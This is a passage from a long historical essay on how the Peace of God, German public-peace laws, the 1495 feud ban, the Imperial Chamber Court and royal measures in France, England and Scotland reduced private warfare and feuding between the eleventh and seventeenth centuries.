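In the terms of the earlier model, excommunication is a penalty that needs no soldiers. Part of it worked only on believers, but being shunned would have hurt a skeptic too, provided that people complied. Shunning an angry lord was risky for a peasant who lived next to his castle. Punishing people who kept up contact was presumably meant to solve this problem, but that punishment also depended on others being willing to shun them.

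A bishop could also impose an interdict, which stopped church services in a whole place and so gave the offender's innocent neighbors a reason to put pressure on him. Gergen (2002), in *The Peace of God and its legal practice in the Eleventh Century*, describes a similar threat. Around 1100, pilgrims from Arras traveled home from Rome, crossed every foreign territory safely, and were then robbed in Flanders by an official of the countess. When the official refused to return the goods, Bishop Lambert of Arras excommunicated him, which was the strongest penalty Lambert could impose on him. Lambert still needed the countess's help, so he asked her to deal with the official under the peace rules and threatened to put the whole castle under a ban if the pilgrims got nothing back.

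Some penalties were more worldly. Under the Truce that Raimbaud described, anyone who killed during the closed days had to go into exile in Jerusalem. At Thérouanne, anyone who denied breaking the peace had to carry a red-hot iron and was judged by how his hand healed. In effect, Raimbaud and his fellow bishops also licensed private violence to enforce the Truce, by declaring that anyone who took vengeance on truce-breakers was guilty of no crime and deserved the blessing of all Christians.

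Some evidence suggests that the Peace and Truce had practical effects. Gergen cites Pierre Riculf, a man at Béziers who confessed to a murder committed on a Friday in Advent, when the Truce was in force. The clergy of the local church sentenced him to seven years in exile, then pardoned him in return for land. Gergen also finds nobles returning stolen property to the abbey of Charroux, and argues that they were applying the canons of 989. That is plausible, but their charters don't mention the canons, and a lord might return property to a monastery for many other reasons.

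The charters also record a less encouraging case. Around 1050, Audebert de Rochemeaux, whose family had a castle close to the abbey, gave back some of its property and agreed to be excommunicated if he broke his word. In 1103 Bertrand of Rochemeaux came before the abbot, admitted to robbery, pillage and murder, and returned goods that his ancestors had taken. Excommunication could evidently bring this family to a settlement, but it didn't prevent further violence.

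### Two armed leagues

In 1038 Archbishop Aimon of Bourges used military force to outlaw military force. Head (1987), in *Andrew of Fleury and the Peace League of Bourges*, calls this the only such case in the early phase of the movement. Nearly everything known about this effort comes from a monk who wrote within about five years of the events.

According to Andrew of Fleury, in *The Peace League of Bourges*, Aimon and his fellow bishops required every male aged fifteen or over to swear to oppose peace-breakers, with arms if necessary, and not to back out even if he lost his property. Priests took banners from the churches and marched with the crowd. Aimon himself swore over relics that neither gifts nor family ties would sway him. Andrew reports that the league did well at first, pulling down castles, and that knights fled from peasants as if from a royal army.

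Then Aimon attacked the castle of Beneciacum, accusing its lord, Stephen, of ignoring the peace. People from fourteen miles around had taken refuge there with their belongings. The league burned it with more than 1,400 men, women and children inside, including Stephen's wife and sons, and went home dancing. Only Stephen survived, and Aimon's men imprisoned him.

Odo of Déols was the last holdout, and Aimon went to war to make him join the pact. Andrew doesn't accuse Odo of any particular raid. When the league's men saw that they were outmatched, they put about two thousand foot soldiers on donkeys, hoping that Odo's side would take them for knights. The trick failed, and the league's army broke and fled along the river Cher, where the bodies piled up so thickly that the enemy crossed on them. Andrew says that seven hundred clerics died in one valley.

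The chronicler's numbers are suspiciously large, and he shaped the story as a lesson in which God rewards the league's humility and then punishes its greed. But he had praised the league's early victories, so he wasn't simply hostile to it, and the sequence of events is believable. The oath solved the problem Olson identified in large groups, where each person would rather leave the fighting to others. But it did nothing to restrain Aimon, who decided who had broken the peace, led the army that punished offenders, and answered to nobody.

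A second popular league followed a similar course. In 1182 Durand, a poor carpenter from Le Puy, reported a vision of the Virgin Mary and founded a sworn brotherhood to restore peace. Its members were called Capuciati after their white hoods, and they also promised to give up dice, taverns and expensive clothes. The movement spread quickly south of the Loire. In 1183 its members helped the royal army crush the *routiers*, bands of mercenaries who lived off plunder.

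The Capuciati then turned on the nobles, who wiped them out with the help of the same *routiers*, though the details are obscure. The nobles' attack was counter-punishment, meaning retaliation against someone for having punished. This time the Capuciati fought without a king's army, which they had beside them when they won. One hostile church chronicler complained that the brotherhood had lost all respect for its superiors and claimed a liberty dating back to Adam and Eve.

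### Did public order collapse around the year 1000?

Historians disagree about what the bishops were reacting to. One view is that the new lords of castles had destroyed public authority, a change Thomas Bisson has called a "feudal revolution". *The Peace of God*, a 1992 collection edited by Thomas Head and Richard Landes, also presents the movement as a response to unchecked warfare and plunder, and calls it perhaps the earliest mass peace movement in history. According to Gergen, Landes himself thinks that laypeople took the initiative and that the movement later became an institution on the Carolingian model.

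Dominique Barthélemy rejects most of this. He sees neither a revolution nor a social crisis, and argues that church councils, relics and decrees against plunder all went back centuries. In Gergen's summary, Barthélemy accepts only two novelties, the peace ceremonies with their fierce curses and the offer of forgiveness for sins. In *The Peace of God and Bishops at War in the Gallic Lands*, he also disputes the view that the bishops were pacifists. Many were warlike, and contemporaries criticized some of the movement's leading promoters, including Aimon. On this account, bishops and princes used the Peace largely to protect their property and extend their authority.

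The canons of Charroux fit Barthélemy's view well, since they are what one would expect from bishops worried about church property. The Truce fits it less well, because a rule that forbade knights to kill each other on Thursdays did little to protect church property. Gergen takes a middle position, borrowing a phrase from Hans-Werner Goetz: a change of order, not disorder.

The dispute matters because nobody can say whether the Peace reduced violence without knowing how much there was before. Canons and chronicles show what bishops wanted but are very bad evidence of how much fighting took place. A run of councils might mean that violence was rising, that bishops were becoming more ambitious, or simply that more documents survived. Monks wrote many of the complaints about violent lords, often during land disputes with those lords, and there are no counts of killings from this period to check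 the complaints against.

### How princes took over the peace

The Truce at Thérouanne, a joint project of the bishop and the count of Flanders, barred anyone "but the count of the land" from riding out on a military expedition while it was in force. Normandy's Truce of 1047, which a council proclaimed after Duke William had defeated a rebellion, likewise exempted the duke and the king of France. With such an exemption, a ruler could use a religious limit on fighting to restrain everyone else while remaining free to fight himself.

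The peace also appealed to kings. Abbot Suger of Saint-Denis celebrated Louis VI of France as the agent of God's peace in 1111 and 1115, although Barthélemy notes that other chroniclers were much less impressed by the bishops who supported him. French kings later based their own enforcement on these peaces, and German rulers borrowed the form for their public peaces. According to Gergen, the program at Montpellier by 1215 included oaths, official guardians of the peace and local armies to use against anyone who broke it.

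The evidence that spiritual sanctions failed until princes backed them with force is suggestive but thin. The closest thing to a test is Toulouges, where the council's record mentions no lay rulers among those in charge. People there ignored the first set of rules within about five years, but one historian whom Soler i Ibáñez cites believes that they obeyed the second. Elsewhere, bishops and princes usually acted together, so it's hard to separate the effect of spiritual sanctions from that of military force.

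Still, the individual cases consistently suggest that excommunication worked best on people who cared about their souls, their burial or their standing, and who could afford to give back what they had taken. In 1047 the count of Auvergne returned several churches to the abbey of Charroux and confessed his own guilt and that of his ancestors. Bishops had no good answer to someone like Odo of Déols, who refused to swear. They could leave him alone, raise their own army, or turn to a prince who already had one.

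## The German public peace in statutes and court records

Around 1100, German nobles began to enforce the bishops' peace with the death penalty. In Alsace they swore to keep a version of the Truce of God, which covered the usual long weekends and holy seasons. A free man who robbed, burned or drew blood at those times would be executed, and a serf would lose his hand. The oath, which Project Gutenberg has in translation, also addressed misuse of the forces that kept the peace, a danger the league at Bourges had ignored. Anyone who called them out against an innocent man, from malice or anger, faced the same penalty as a peace-breaker, and the leaders had to guard against "rash or unwise action in enforcing it".

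Over the next four centuries, German rulers went back and forth between limiting feuds and forbidding them.

### From oath to royal command

The peace that Henry IV signed at Mainz in 1103 applied on every day of the year. The nobles swore that for four years nobody would attack or burn another man's house, hold him for ransom, wound him or kill him. An offender would lose his eyes or a hand, and so would anyone who defended him. If he hid in a castle, the nobles would besiege it for three days and then destroy it unless the defenders gave him up. If he fled the country, his lord would take back his fief (the land he held in return for service), and his relatives would take his inheritance.

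That last provision meant that a fugitive's lord and relatives, who would normally have sheltered him, stood to gain if he stayed away. Angermeier, in *Landfriedenspolitik und Landfriedensgesetzgebung unter den Staufern*, also notes that the imperial peaces broke with the older system of compensation payments by threatening every rank with the same bodily punishments. But the oath of 1103 still allowed a man to injure an enemy he met on the road, unless the enemy reached somebody's house or castle.

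Frederick I, known as Barbarossa, issued his peace of 1152 (dated 1156 in the Project Gutenberg translation) as a command. Anyone who killed would be put to death, unless he could prove in a judicial duel that he had acted in self-defense. Anyone who wounded another would lose a hand. Frederick made no exception for a properly declared feud, so on a literal reading he had banned feuding altogether. He also counted many acts other than fighting as breaches of the peace, including selling grain above the price the local count had fixed.

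In 1158 Frederick Barbarossa tried to impose a similar peace in Italy. Everyone between 18 and 70 had to swear to the peace and renew the oath every five years, and anyone with a grievance had to take it to a judge. Fines rose with rank, from 6 pounds of gold for an ordinary vassal to 50 for a duke and 100 for a city. Judges who failed to punish a breach had to make good the victim's loss and pay a further fine to the treasury. This is an early example of holding superiors liable for weak enforcement.

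By 1186 Frederick had retreated from his earlier laws. His edict that year required three days' notice before a feud, which makes sense only if he expected feuds to continue. The earlier laws may reflect his ambitions more than his power. According to Angermeier, newly elected kings from 1125 on proclaimed a peace for the whole Empire much as a modern government announces its program.

### Courts first, then three days' notice

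Frederick II's peace of Mainz in 1235 allowed feuds only as a last resort. Except in immediate self-defense, it forbade anyone to avenge an injury until he had taken his complaint to a judge and pursued it to a verdict. If he then failed to get justice, he could attack, but only after declaring his enmity in daylight and waiting three full days.

A weak ruler should find this rule easier to enforce than a total ban. In the toll example, suing was worth 10 to the knight and feuding was worth 20, so a total ban needed an expected penalty above 10. Suppose instead that the knight may lawfully feud if he wins in court and the city ignores the judgment, which happens three times in ten. This adds 6 to the value of suing (0.3 × 20), so an expected penalty above 4 is enough to make him sue first.

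Frederick II hardly tried to enforce even this much. Angermeier searched the records of his later reign and found no case of the emperor invoking the peace of 1235. Frederick's son Conrad IV cited it once, in 1241, in an order to return a monastery's runaway serfs. Many feuds broke out in these years, and neither the combatants nor the peacemakers mentioned the peace. When the archbishop of Mainz attacked Worms without notice, the citizens complained to Conrad that he was supposed to protect them.

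The one practical result was a new imperial court judge, Albert of Rosswach, who took office in September 1235 and stopped work the following year. Angermeier finds no sign that he or his successor did anything to enforce the peace. In Sicily, where Frederick had real officials, he ordered his chief justice in 1245 to stop people from taking the law into their own hands. Frederick wanted the same thing in both countries, so the difference probably lay in his administration.

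The rule requiring notice before an attack lasted longer. *Rechtssprüche des Reichshofes* summarizes an imperial court ruling of 1338 that required a declaration by messenger or letter, followed by three full days and nights of peace for both sides. Anyone who attacked sooner lost his legal rights and his honor. Charles IV was therefore restating existing law when he put three days' notice into the Golden Bull of 1356. The delay gave a victim time to hide his cattle or find a mediator, and judges could check whether it had been observed as easily as they could for the closed days of the Truce of God.

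A feud between the city of Regensburg and the knight Hans Staufer shows how these rules worked in practice. Staufer claimed a share of the tax that Regensburg's Jews paid. He did what the peace of 1235 required and sued, in a regional court at Nuremberg that his own lord controlled. He won in late 1412, and the court then authorized him to attack Regensburg's merchants and seize their goods until he had his money.

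The city refused to recognize the court, and in 1415 King Sigismund voided the court's verdict. But the city kept receiving letters of enmity, and by April 1417, 134 people had declared themselves Staufer's helpers. That month, while the neighboring dukes were away at the Council of Constance, Regensburg's troops captured the castle where he lived. They failed to capture Staufer but took his relatives, who had no part in the feud. Staufer's lord promptly declared enmity too. The city returned the castle and paid for repairs, and arbitrators settled the dispute in 1418.

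Regensburg's account books put the cost at 1,128 pounds of pennies over seven years, or 15% of the spending they record. More than two thirds of this cost came from the attack and its immediate aftermath. The city eventually won, but the expense made superior force look like a poor way to deal with one knight. In the following decades, the city did not attack an opponent's castle again.

### What changed at Worms in 1495

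Maximilian's law of August 7, 1495 was much blunter: "We have abolished all publicly proclaimed feuds throughout the Empire" (translated by Brady in *Documents on the Reform of the Empire*). Under this law, people who failed in court no longer had the right to fight.

Deutschlandmuseum credits the princes and imperial cities with persuading Maximilian to act against knights who made the roads dangerous and then sold travelers protection. Maximilian also had his own reason to act, because he needed the Empire's money and soldiers against the Turks. He opened the law with a long complaint about attacks on Christendom.

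Several of the twelve articles targeted the people around a feuder. Nobody was allowed to feed, house, supply or otherwise help him. Any alliance that obliged others to protect him was void. His fiefs went back to his lord, who could keep them for as long as the feuder lived. If this law had been in force and enforced in 1417, each of Staufer's 134 helpers would have admitted to breaking it by signing his name.

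Suspects had to deny their guilt on oath, and anyone who refused or stayed away counted as guilty. Everyone nearby had to chase an attacker "as though the injury were their own". Maximilian also limited his own power of mercy by promising not to lift the imperial ban until the victim had received satisfaction and agreed.

The law that abolished the feud still relied heavily on private violence, since it allowed anyone to attack a man under the ban. This required little from the authorities and could work against a man with few friends, but most people would sensibly avoid attacking a man with a castle.

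For such cases the law provided for a campaign, which the annual assembly of princes and cities was to organize. The money was to come from the Common Penny, the Empire's first direct tax, which parish priests collected. Someone worth 500 florins paid half a florin, someone worth 1,000 paid one florin, and anyone richer decided how much more to pay. The Empire levied the tax for the last time in 1544 and then went back to asking each member for a quota of troops or money. Baumbach judges the measures as a whole more favorably, stressing that the Empire gradually adopted and improved them during the sixteenth century.

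### The Imperial Chamber Court and its enforcers

Ranieri (2012), in *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)*, describes the court as compensation for the loss of the right to feud, which is close to how Broman and Vanberg model it. A presiding judge and sixteen others served the whole Empire. At least half of the sixteen had to have legal training, and the rest had to be at least knights. The nobles soon found that they couldn't do the work without studying law, and legal education became the only qualification that mattered.

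The imperial fiscal, a prosecutor who represented the emperor, could bring a case over a breach of the peace. Anyone harmed by the breach could also bring one, without waiting for an official to act. The court also heard civil appeals, complaints that a lower court had refused or delayed justice, and suits by subjects against their own rulers. Ranieri gives the suits against rulers much of the credit for keeping princes within the law.

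The Imperial Chamber Court was slow. In its early years it moved from place to place and stopped work several times before settling in Speyer in 1527. All proceedings were in writing. The plaintiff had to break his claim into numbered assertions, and witnesses' statements had to go into the file. Two judges then each studied the file and wrote an opinion for their colleagues. Suits by subjects generally dragged on and often ended in a settlement. Feuds usually ended in one too, so a settled suit wasn't necessarily a failure, and lawsuits destroyed less property than feuds did. But the delay was a drawback for a knight who had lost his cattle and wanted a quick decision.

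The court had no soldiers, so its judgments depended on whoever would carry them out. For example, Franz von Sickingen was a Rhineland knight who raised mercenary armies. Maximilian outlawed him under the imperial ban in 1515 for feuding with the city of Worms, but took him into imperial service within a few years, evidently because hiring him and his thousands of men was more useful than punishing him.

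In 1522 Sickingen declared a feud against the archbishop of Trier and besieged his city. The siege failed within about a week, and a second sentence of outlawry followed. This time the princes of Trier, Hesse and the Palatinate had their own reasons to enforce it. In the spring of 1523 their heavy guns wrecked the new fortifications of his castle at Landstuhl in a few days, and Sickingen surrendered, fatally wounded. That summer the Swabian League, an alliance of princes, nobles and cities in southern Germany, destroyed 23 castles belonging to Franconian knights whom it accused of supporting another notorious feuder.

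These alliances were voluntary. The Empire's more permanent solution was the Circles, regional groups of territories that it created in 1500 and increased to ten in 1512. They gradually took over keeping the peace and enforcing the court's judgments. The execution ordinance of 1555 set a fixed procedure for this. Each Circle chose a colonel who could call up its members' troops. If they weren't enough, he asked neighboring Circles for help, up to a total of five. If five Circles weren't enough, the archbishop of Mainz summoned representatives of the whole Empire. A local prince could now start enforcing a judgment without waiting for the emperor or the next assembly.

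### Wilhelm von Grumbach, from lawsuit to scaffold

The best-known test of this system began with Wilhelm von Grumbach, a knight who obeyed the law. He held land in Franconia from the bishop of Würzburg and was on bad terms with him. In the early 1550s he supported a margrave who was plundering the region. When the margrave lost, the bishop seized Grumbach's estates.

Grumbach took the bishop to the Imperial Chamber Court and won an order for their return. The bishop kept them, and nobody enforced the order. In terms of the earlier model, the chance of enforcement turned out to be zero.

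In April 1558 Grumbach's men killed the bishop, apparently while trying to kidnap him. Grumbach denied responsibility and pleaded his case before the imperial assembly the next year, without success. In October 1563 he captured the city of Würzburg with a small army and forced the cathedral clergy to sign a treaty restoring his land. Emperor Ferdinand I annulled the treaty and put him under the ban.

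For three years the ban achieved very little because Duke John Frederick of Saxony sheltered Grumbach at Gotha. The duke's father had lost the title of elector to another branch of the family, and Grumbach encouraged the duke to think he could recover it, partly with the help of a peasant boy who claimed to talk to angels. Late in 1566 the next emperor, Maximilian II, outlawed the duke too and assigned enforcement to Elector Augustus of Saxony, who held the title the duke wanted.

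Augustus besieged Gotha through the winter, and in April 1567 the garrison mutinied and surrendered. Executioners quartered Grumbach in the marketplace. The duke spent his remaining 28 years as a prisoner, and Augustus took several of the duke's districts as security for the cost of the siege.

The authorities enforced the public peace against Grumbach once he threatened a powerful neighbor, though they had done nothing to help him when he held a valid judgment against a bishop. Liability for sheltering an outlaw also mattered, since the emperor could reach Grumbach only by going after the duke who protected him. The duke knew the penalty and sheltered Grumbach anyway, so the liability did not deter him, but long afterward it allowed the emperor to remove him.

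### Legal institution or protection racket?

The ban of 1495 either replaced one legal system with another or suppressed a form of organized crime, depending on what feuding had been. Brunner argued that the feud was a legal institution through which lords defended their rights, and his view still shapes the field. Later historians drew on his work to describe feuding as restrained, purposeful violence, a view Sharp finds summed up in Christine Reinle's widely accepted definition of the feud.

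Algazi's protection-racket theory does not require lords to have conspired, because lords who raided each other's peasants for separate reasons would still have left every peasant in need of a lord. The theory explains who suffered better than Brunner's model does. It has more difficulty explaining the politics of 1495, when the princes, who were the greatest lords, pushed to abolish feuding. They may have wanted to be the only ones selling protection, as Tilly's account of state making suggests.

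Brunner was also a committed National Socialist, and his critics have argued that he wanted to make political violence respectable. Sharp thinks this argument weakens an otherwise strong case, because plenty of people in Weimar Germany openly approved of political violence, and medieval Germans themselves used the word *Fehde* for what Brunner described. Sharp's own objection is that historians have concentrated on the rules and explained away evidence of violence that doesn't fit them.

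He examines three feuds that historians have known about since the nineteenth century. In a territorial war in the Harz mountains between 1336 and 1349, the bishop of Halberstadt personally threw a torch into the nuns' dormitory at a convent that had supported his rivals. His opponent, Count Albrecht of Regenstein, raided Halberstadt on Christmas Eve while the townspeople were in church, and killed many of them. One of the bishop's knights later killed the count and, finding no tree nearby, hanged the body from his lance.

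The other two feuds are stronger evidence against the idea that custom restrained feuders. In 1378 the abbot of Fulda tried to capture the town of Hersfeld, and in the feud that followed his men raped captured townswomen in front of the walls. When the town accused him before the imperial court, he didn't deny it but replied that one of his own courts had awarded him the townspeople's lives, goods and dependents, so his men were guilty of nothing. During the Soest feud of 1444 to 1449, a cavalry captain warned the town that women who went out to bring in the harvest would face capture and rape, "as it is customary to inflict upon one's enemies".

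These cases show that a lawful feud could be atrocious and that feuders could cite custom to defend atrocities, but not how often that happened. A prince or someone of similar rank led at least one side in each feud, and each was fought over territory or a town's independence. A quarrel over a mill or a toll may well have fit Reinle's definition better.

Sharp's cases also bear on the theory that criminalizing the feud at first made it worse. According to this theory, feuds became more savage at the end of the fifteenth century because princes and cities had begun to treat feuders as criminals, who then had less reason to keep the rules. Sharp points out that the evidence comes almost entirely from feuds between Nuremberg and the lesser nobles of Franconia, and that comparable brutality appears in the fourteenth century. The theory is therefore doubtful as a general account, although it could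 still be right about Franconia.

Zmora's work on Franconia explains why nobles kept feuding with the neighbors, relatives and lords they depended on. They lived close together, held overlapping rights and knew each other's business. A noble who let one neighbor take a meadow could expect others to test him, and he also became less attractive as an ally or a son-in-law. Backing down over a small claim could therefore lose him far more than the claim was worth.

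Many of the feuders Zmora studied were wealthy men who held office under princes and lent them money, so he also rejects the old view that feuders were impoverished robber knights. If he is right, a better court wouldn't have satisfied them, since a judgment could return a disputed meadow without showing anyone that its owner was dangerous to cross.

### What the records exaggerate and what they miss

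Sharp, relying on Stuart Carroll's research, finds that feuding flourished well into the seventeenth century, although the laws alone would put its end in 1495, or perhaps even in 1152. The law was also less settled than the text from Worms suggests. Charles V's criminal code of 1532, the Carolina, prescribed beheading for anyone who wrongfully feuded, but it exempted people who had the emperor's permission or a lawful and compelling reason. A defendant could therefore still argue that his feud was just.

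Court files bring us closer to events, but plaintiffs wrote much of what is in them. A person who alleged a breach of the peace could go straight to the Imperial Chamber Court, so plaintiffs had a reason to describe a scuffle over a boundary as a breach of the peace. Lists of damage have a similar bias because people drew them up to claim compensation, but a lord who listed burned farms had no particular reason to record what had happened to the farmers. The files also leave out quarrels that arbitrators settled privately and threats that worked without being carried out.

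Cities kept better archives than knights did. Most surviving evidence about Staufer's feud with Regensburg comes from the city, which carried off his private archive along with his furniture. A Regensburg clerk, annoyed with Staufer, was badly wrong to describe him as a poor knight. Two years into the feud, Staufer had 900 florins to lend to his lord.

These biases make it hard to say when feuding declined. More cases in the court's files might mean more violence, or more people who preferred suing to fighting. The ban also gave attackers good reason not to declare a feud by letter, and the records might describe those who attacked without one as robbers or murderers. Part of the apparent decline could therefore be a change in how the records labeled attacks.

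### Why feuding ended

The Imperial Chamber Court can't have been enough by itself to end feuding, which continued for more than a century after the court was founded. But it did give people with grievances somewhere to take them, and it told princes whom they could lawfully attack. Grumbach's early history suggests that the court could not yet replace force because a bishop could ignore its orders.

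There is better evidence that princely armies helped suppress feuds, at least the largest ones. Landstuhl was destroyed 28 years after the ban, as a direct result of the arrival of siege guns. Afterwards, the only knight who fought a prince on Sickingen's scale was Grumbach, who needed a duke's fortress to survive as long as he did. Guns required money, and because the Empire's own tax had failed, the money came mostly from the princes' territories. Statistical work on fiscal reform in those territories tests more directly how much revenue mattered.

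Armies explain less about the many smaller quarrels that involved no siege. In these, the nobles' dependence on princes probably mattered more. A man who drew a salary as a prince's district official could lose it by feuding with the prince's other servants. This fits Zmora's picture of nobles who lived among the people they fought. But office-holders were among the most active feuders in the fifteenth century, so holding office wasn't enough to stop nobles from feuding. It may have begun to restrain them only when princes could pay their officials from taxes and no longer needed to borrow from them.

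Making the feud a crime probably mattered most for its effect on helpers. Knights had feuded openly, announcing their quarrels and recruiting friends by letter. After 1495, such a letter was evidence against the knight and everyone who signed it. That should have made it harder to gather a following, although Sickingen and Grumbach both managed it, and there is no good count of helpers before and after the ban.

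On balance, the evidence suggests that large feuds ended mainly because princes had guns and tax revenue, with the court and the ban directing their force. The evidence on why ordinary nobles stopped feuding is much weaker. If Carroll is right that rulers did not control elite violence until the early eighteenth century, the law of 1495 came early in a change that took more than two hundred years. Meanwhile, the princes kept their own armies and continued to fight wars against each other.

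## How France, England and Scotland ended private war

In the Empire, the ban on feuding, the new court and the princes' siege guns all arrived within a few decades of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Comparing France, England and Scotland helps a little, because if private war ended in a kingdom that lacked a mechanism, that mechanism can't have been essential.

In *Murder Will Out*, Grant (2013) credits the historian Jenny Wormald with the idea of a spectrum of feuding societies, running from England, where royal law took over early, to Albania, where tribal feuds lasted into the twentieth century. France and Scotland started further from the English end, and Scotland took longest to reach it.

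### France: bans, bargains and a standing army

Early French kings could punish a violent lord but could not stop lords from fighting. In 1114 a church council excommunicated Thomas of Marle, who held castles near Laon, and stripped him of his knight's belt in his absence. Louis VI then captured two castles from Thomas's men and hanged some of the defenders. Fifteen years later, in 1130, he had to march against Thomas again, at Coucy. One of the king's allies fatally wounded Thomas, who even then refused to free the merchants he was holding. Louis freed them and took much of the family's wealth, but Thomas's son still inherited Coucy. Hostile churchmen wrote most of what we know about Thomas and may have exaggerated his cruelty.

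Later kings also made general rules, such as the *quarantaine-le-roi*, or "king's forty days", usually credited to Philip II or Louis IX. After a killing or other injury, the two principals could fight at once, but for forty days nobody could attack relatives who had been absent from the original quarrel. Doing so was treason. The delay gave relatives time to hear about the quarrel and seek an *asseurement*, a sworn guarantee of peace that a court could impose on an unwilling enemy. Feuding remained legal, but the rule made it harder for a feud to spread.

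In 1258 Louis IX went further and told his subjects in the diocese of Le Puy that he had forbidden all wars in the kingdom, along with arson and attacks on plowmen. Philip IV's ban of 1296 applied only while the king's own war lasted, because he needed his nobles to fight for him rather than against each other.

Historians once read these bans as a single program that grew out of the Peace of God. Raymond Cazelles argued instead that they were unconnected responses to temporary problems. Firnhaber-Baker (2006), in *From God's Peace to the King's Order*, takes a middle position. The bans appeared over a century or more, during which eight kings reigned. Some deliberately built on earlier ones, but the reasoning behind them changed, from the religious language of Louis IX to newer theories of royal authority under Philip IV and John II.

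The bans didn't stop the fighting. In *Violence and the State in Languedoc 1250-1400*, Firnhaber-Baker counts nearly a hundred wars in Languedoc and the Auvergne. Royal officers often intervened, but they negotiated settlements more than they imposed justice, and they frequently recognized a lord's rights. When they prosecuted, they often charged a lord with carrying arms illegally or attacking someone under royal protection, which was easier to prove than an unlawful war.

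Many of these cases ended in a fine or a pardon. Firnhaber-Baker told Medieval News (2009) that she had read fourteenth-century pardons for what looked like banditry and found that many of the bandits were nobles fighting longer wars. Pardons were often a sign of weakness, but a lord who asked for one admitted that the king had the right to judge him. Firnhaber-Baker attributes the growth of royal authority as much to local cooperation as to conflict, which makes sense if a lord who was losing a war welcomed a royal officer who could end it.

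Meanwhile, lords were falling behind the king militarily. In *Techniques of seigneurial war in the fourteenth century*, Firnhaber-Baker (2010) uses court records from dozens of wars to show that lords lacked the money and administration to copy his large infantry forces, siege engines and artillery. She also finds that lords fought mainly over land, money and power rather than wounded honor. Better courts and stronger royal armies should make the most difference in such disputes.

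In 1439 Charles VII forbade anyone to raise troops without his permission, and in 1445 he began organizing a standing army. Lords' wars became much rarer, though large-scale violence by nobles returned when royal authority broke down in the religious wars after 1562.

### England: early courts and weak kings

The English king's peace originally protected only particular people, places and times, such as travelers on the main roads. Royal judges gradually extended it to almost everyone. By the late twelfth century homicide was a plea of the crown, a case reserved for the king's judges, and local juries had to report suspected killers to them. The victim's family could still bring its own accusation, but if it accepted money and dropped the case, the king could continue it and the killer might still hang. The king also took a convicted killer's goods, which gave him a financial reason to prosecute.

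English kings could enforce the peace against great lords too. When the earls of Gloucester and Hereford fought over land on the Welsh border in defiance of Edward I, he imprisoned both in 1292 and fined Gloucester 10,000 marks and Hereford 1,000.

Central courts alone did not end private war in England. Under Henry VI, who became king as a baby in 1422 and never ruled effectively, the Percy and Neville families fought in Yorkshire, and the earl of Devon led an army against his local rivals. The earl's son and his men murdered Nicholas Radford, an elderly lawyer and justice of the peace who had advised the other side. In 1470, with Edward IV's hold on the throne in doubt, Lord Berkeley and Viscount Lisle fought a battle at Nibley Green in Gloucestershire over an inheritance disputed for about fifty years, and Lisle was killed.

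The courts had stayed open throughout, but they relied on sheriffs, jurors and justices who lived among the great lords and often took their money. A lord might pack a jury or frighten it. Lords also kept retainers, men who wore their badge and fought for them in return for fees and protection. They had done so under strong kings too, so retaining alone can't explain the violence. Under Henry, however, nobody could make the greatest lords settle, especially after his mental collapse in 1453. In the earlier model's terms, the chance that a judgment took effect depended heavily on who was king.

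Henry VII, who took the throne in 1485, made many nobles sign bonds under which they would owe him large sums if they misbehaved. In 1507 his judges fined Lord Bergavenny about £70,000 for keeping 471 illegal retainers. The king let him settle for a small part of the fine but could still demand the rest.

### Scotland: making the feud settle

Scottish kin groups had an established way to end a feud. The killer's side paid compensation, called assythment, and the dead man's family issued a letter of slains, which formally forgave the killer. The killer then normally sought a remission, or royal pardon. Drawing on the anthropologist Max Gluckman's idea of "the peace in the feud", Wormald argued that these settlements kept feuds from escalating.

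In *The extent and nature of feuding in Scotland, 1573-1625*, Brown (1983) thinks this plays down the bloodshed. He points out that James VI, who knew feuding nobles well, complained that they liked to "bang it out bravely". Brown found 139 conflicts that people at the time called feuds, and added others that were fought or settled in the same way, for a total of about 390. The causes of half are unknown. Of the rest, 40% began over land, tithes or other material interests, 23% over an earlier killing, 17% over offices and jurisdictions, and 13% over honor. More than 60% took place in the Lowlands rather than the Highlands or Borders, although Lowland records are better. About half apparently lasted a year or less, and 44 lasted over twenty years. So Wormald was right that many feuds ended quickly, but a short feud could still be bloody.

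James's early attempts at peacemaking failed. In 1587 he gave a banquet for his nobles, after which men who had been feuding walked hand in hand through Edinburgh, but the number of feuds kept rising. In 1595 he ordered the leaders of seven feuds to submit to arbitration, and they mostly ignored or evaded the order.

The act of 1598 was more practical. Brown explains that each side proposed arbitrators, who had thirty days to decide. They could also choose one of themselves as umpire, who had another thirty days. If that failed, they had to send the points they disagreed on to the king, who would impose a settlement that nobody could appeal. Arbitrators who abandoned the job or dragged it out faced a fine of £1,000 each.

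This procedure applied if nobody had died or if both sides had killed. If only one side had killed, the victim's family could take the killer to court but could not take revenge on his innocent relatives. If they failed to prosecute, the king could. The act therefore let killers avoid trial if both families had killed someone. It also gave a bereaved family a reason to kill, since that would move the whole dispute to arbitration. Brown still thinks a harsher law would probably have failed. Even this one passed only on a divided vote. The king's friend the earl of Mar led the opposition because he didn't want to settle a feud of his own.

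By 1604 James felt strong enough to challenge the idea of feuding itself. Until then his council had relied on assurances, in which enemies promised not to attack each other for a fixed period. James now objected that such a promise implied they were free to fight when it expired. The council was to treat new acts of revenge simply as crimes, though it went on using assurances for years.

Brown's yearly count of active feuds reached 67 in 1602, four years after the act. It fell to between 40 and 50 after 1603, dropped more steeply from 1608, and stood at 5 in 1625. Most of his evidence comes from government papers, so the decline could partly reflect officials losing interest. To check this, he also counted the feuds the government handled each year. The two counts moved similarly, but about a quarter of all feuds never reached the government. He concludes that the main trend was real. In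 the western isles and parts of the Highlands, feuding continued on a smaller scale for at least another century.

### Comparing the three kingdoms

| | France | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal force | Growing advantage over lords, then a standing army | No standing army; kings relied on loyal lords | A guard of forty men; the king relied on nobles |
| Court access | Royal officers often mediated | Strong central courts from an early date | The king's council pushed parties into arbitration or court |
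| Liability of lords | Captains answered for their soldiers | Bonds and fines for illegal retainers | Landowners answered for their men |
| Rewards of royal service | Paid commands in the king's army | Offices and grants of land | Offices, titles and access to the king |
| Pardon and compensation | Both common | Pardons common; compensation no longer protected a killer | Both remained central |

Scotland is the best evidence that a king could suppress private war without a large army. Between 1603 and 1611 James used his forty guards as a mobile police force, but they were useful mainly against minor offenders. Against powerful ones he needed other nobles to cooperate. But in all three kingdoms private war became rare only when the king could defeat any lord who refused to settle, with his own troops or his supporters'.

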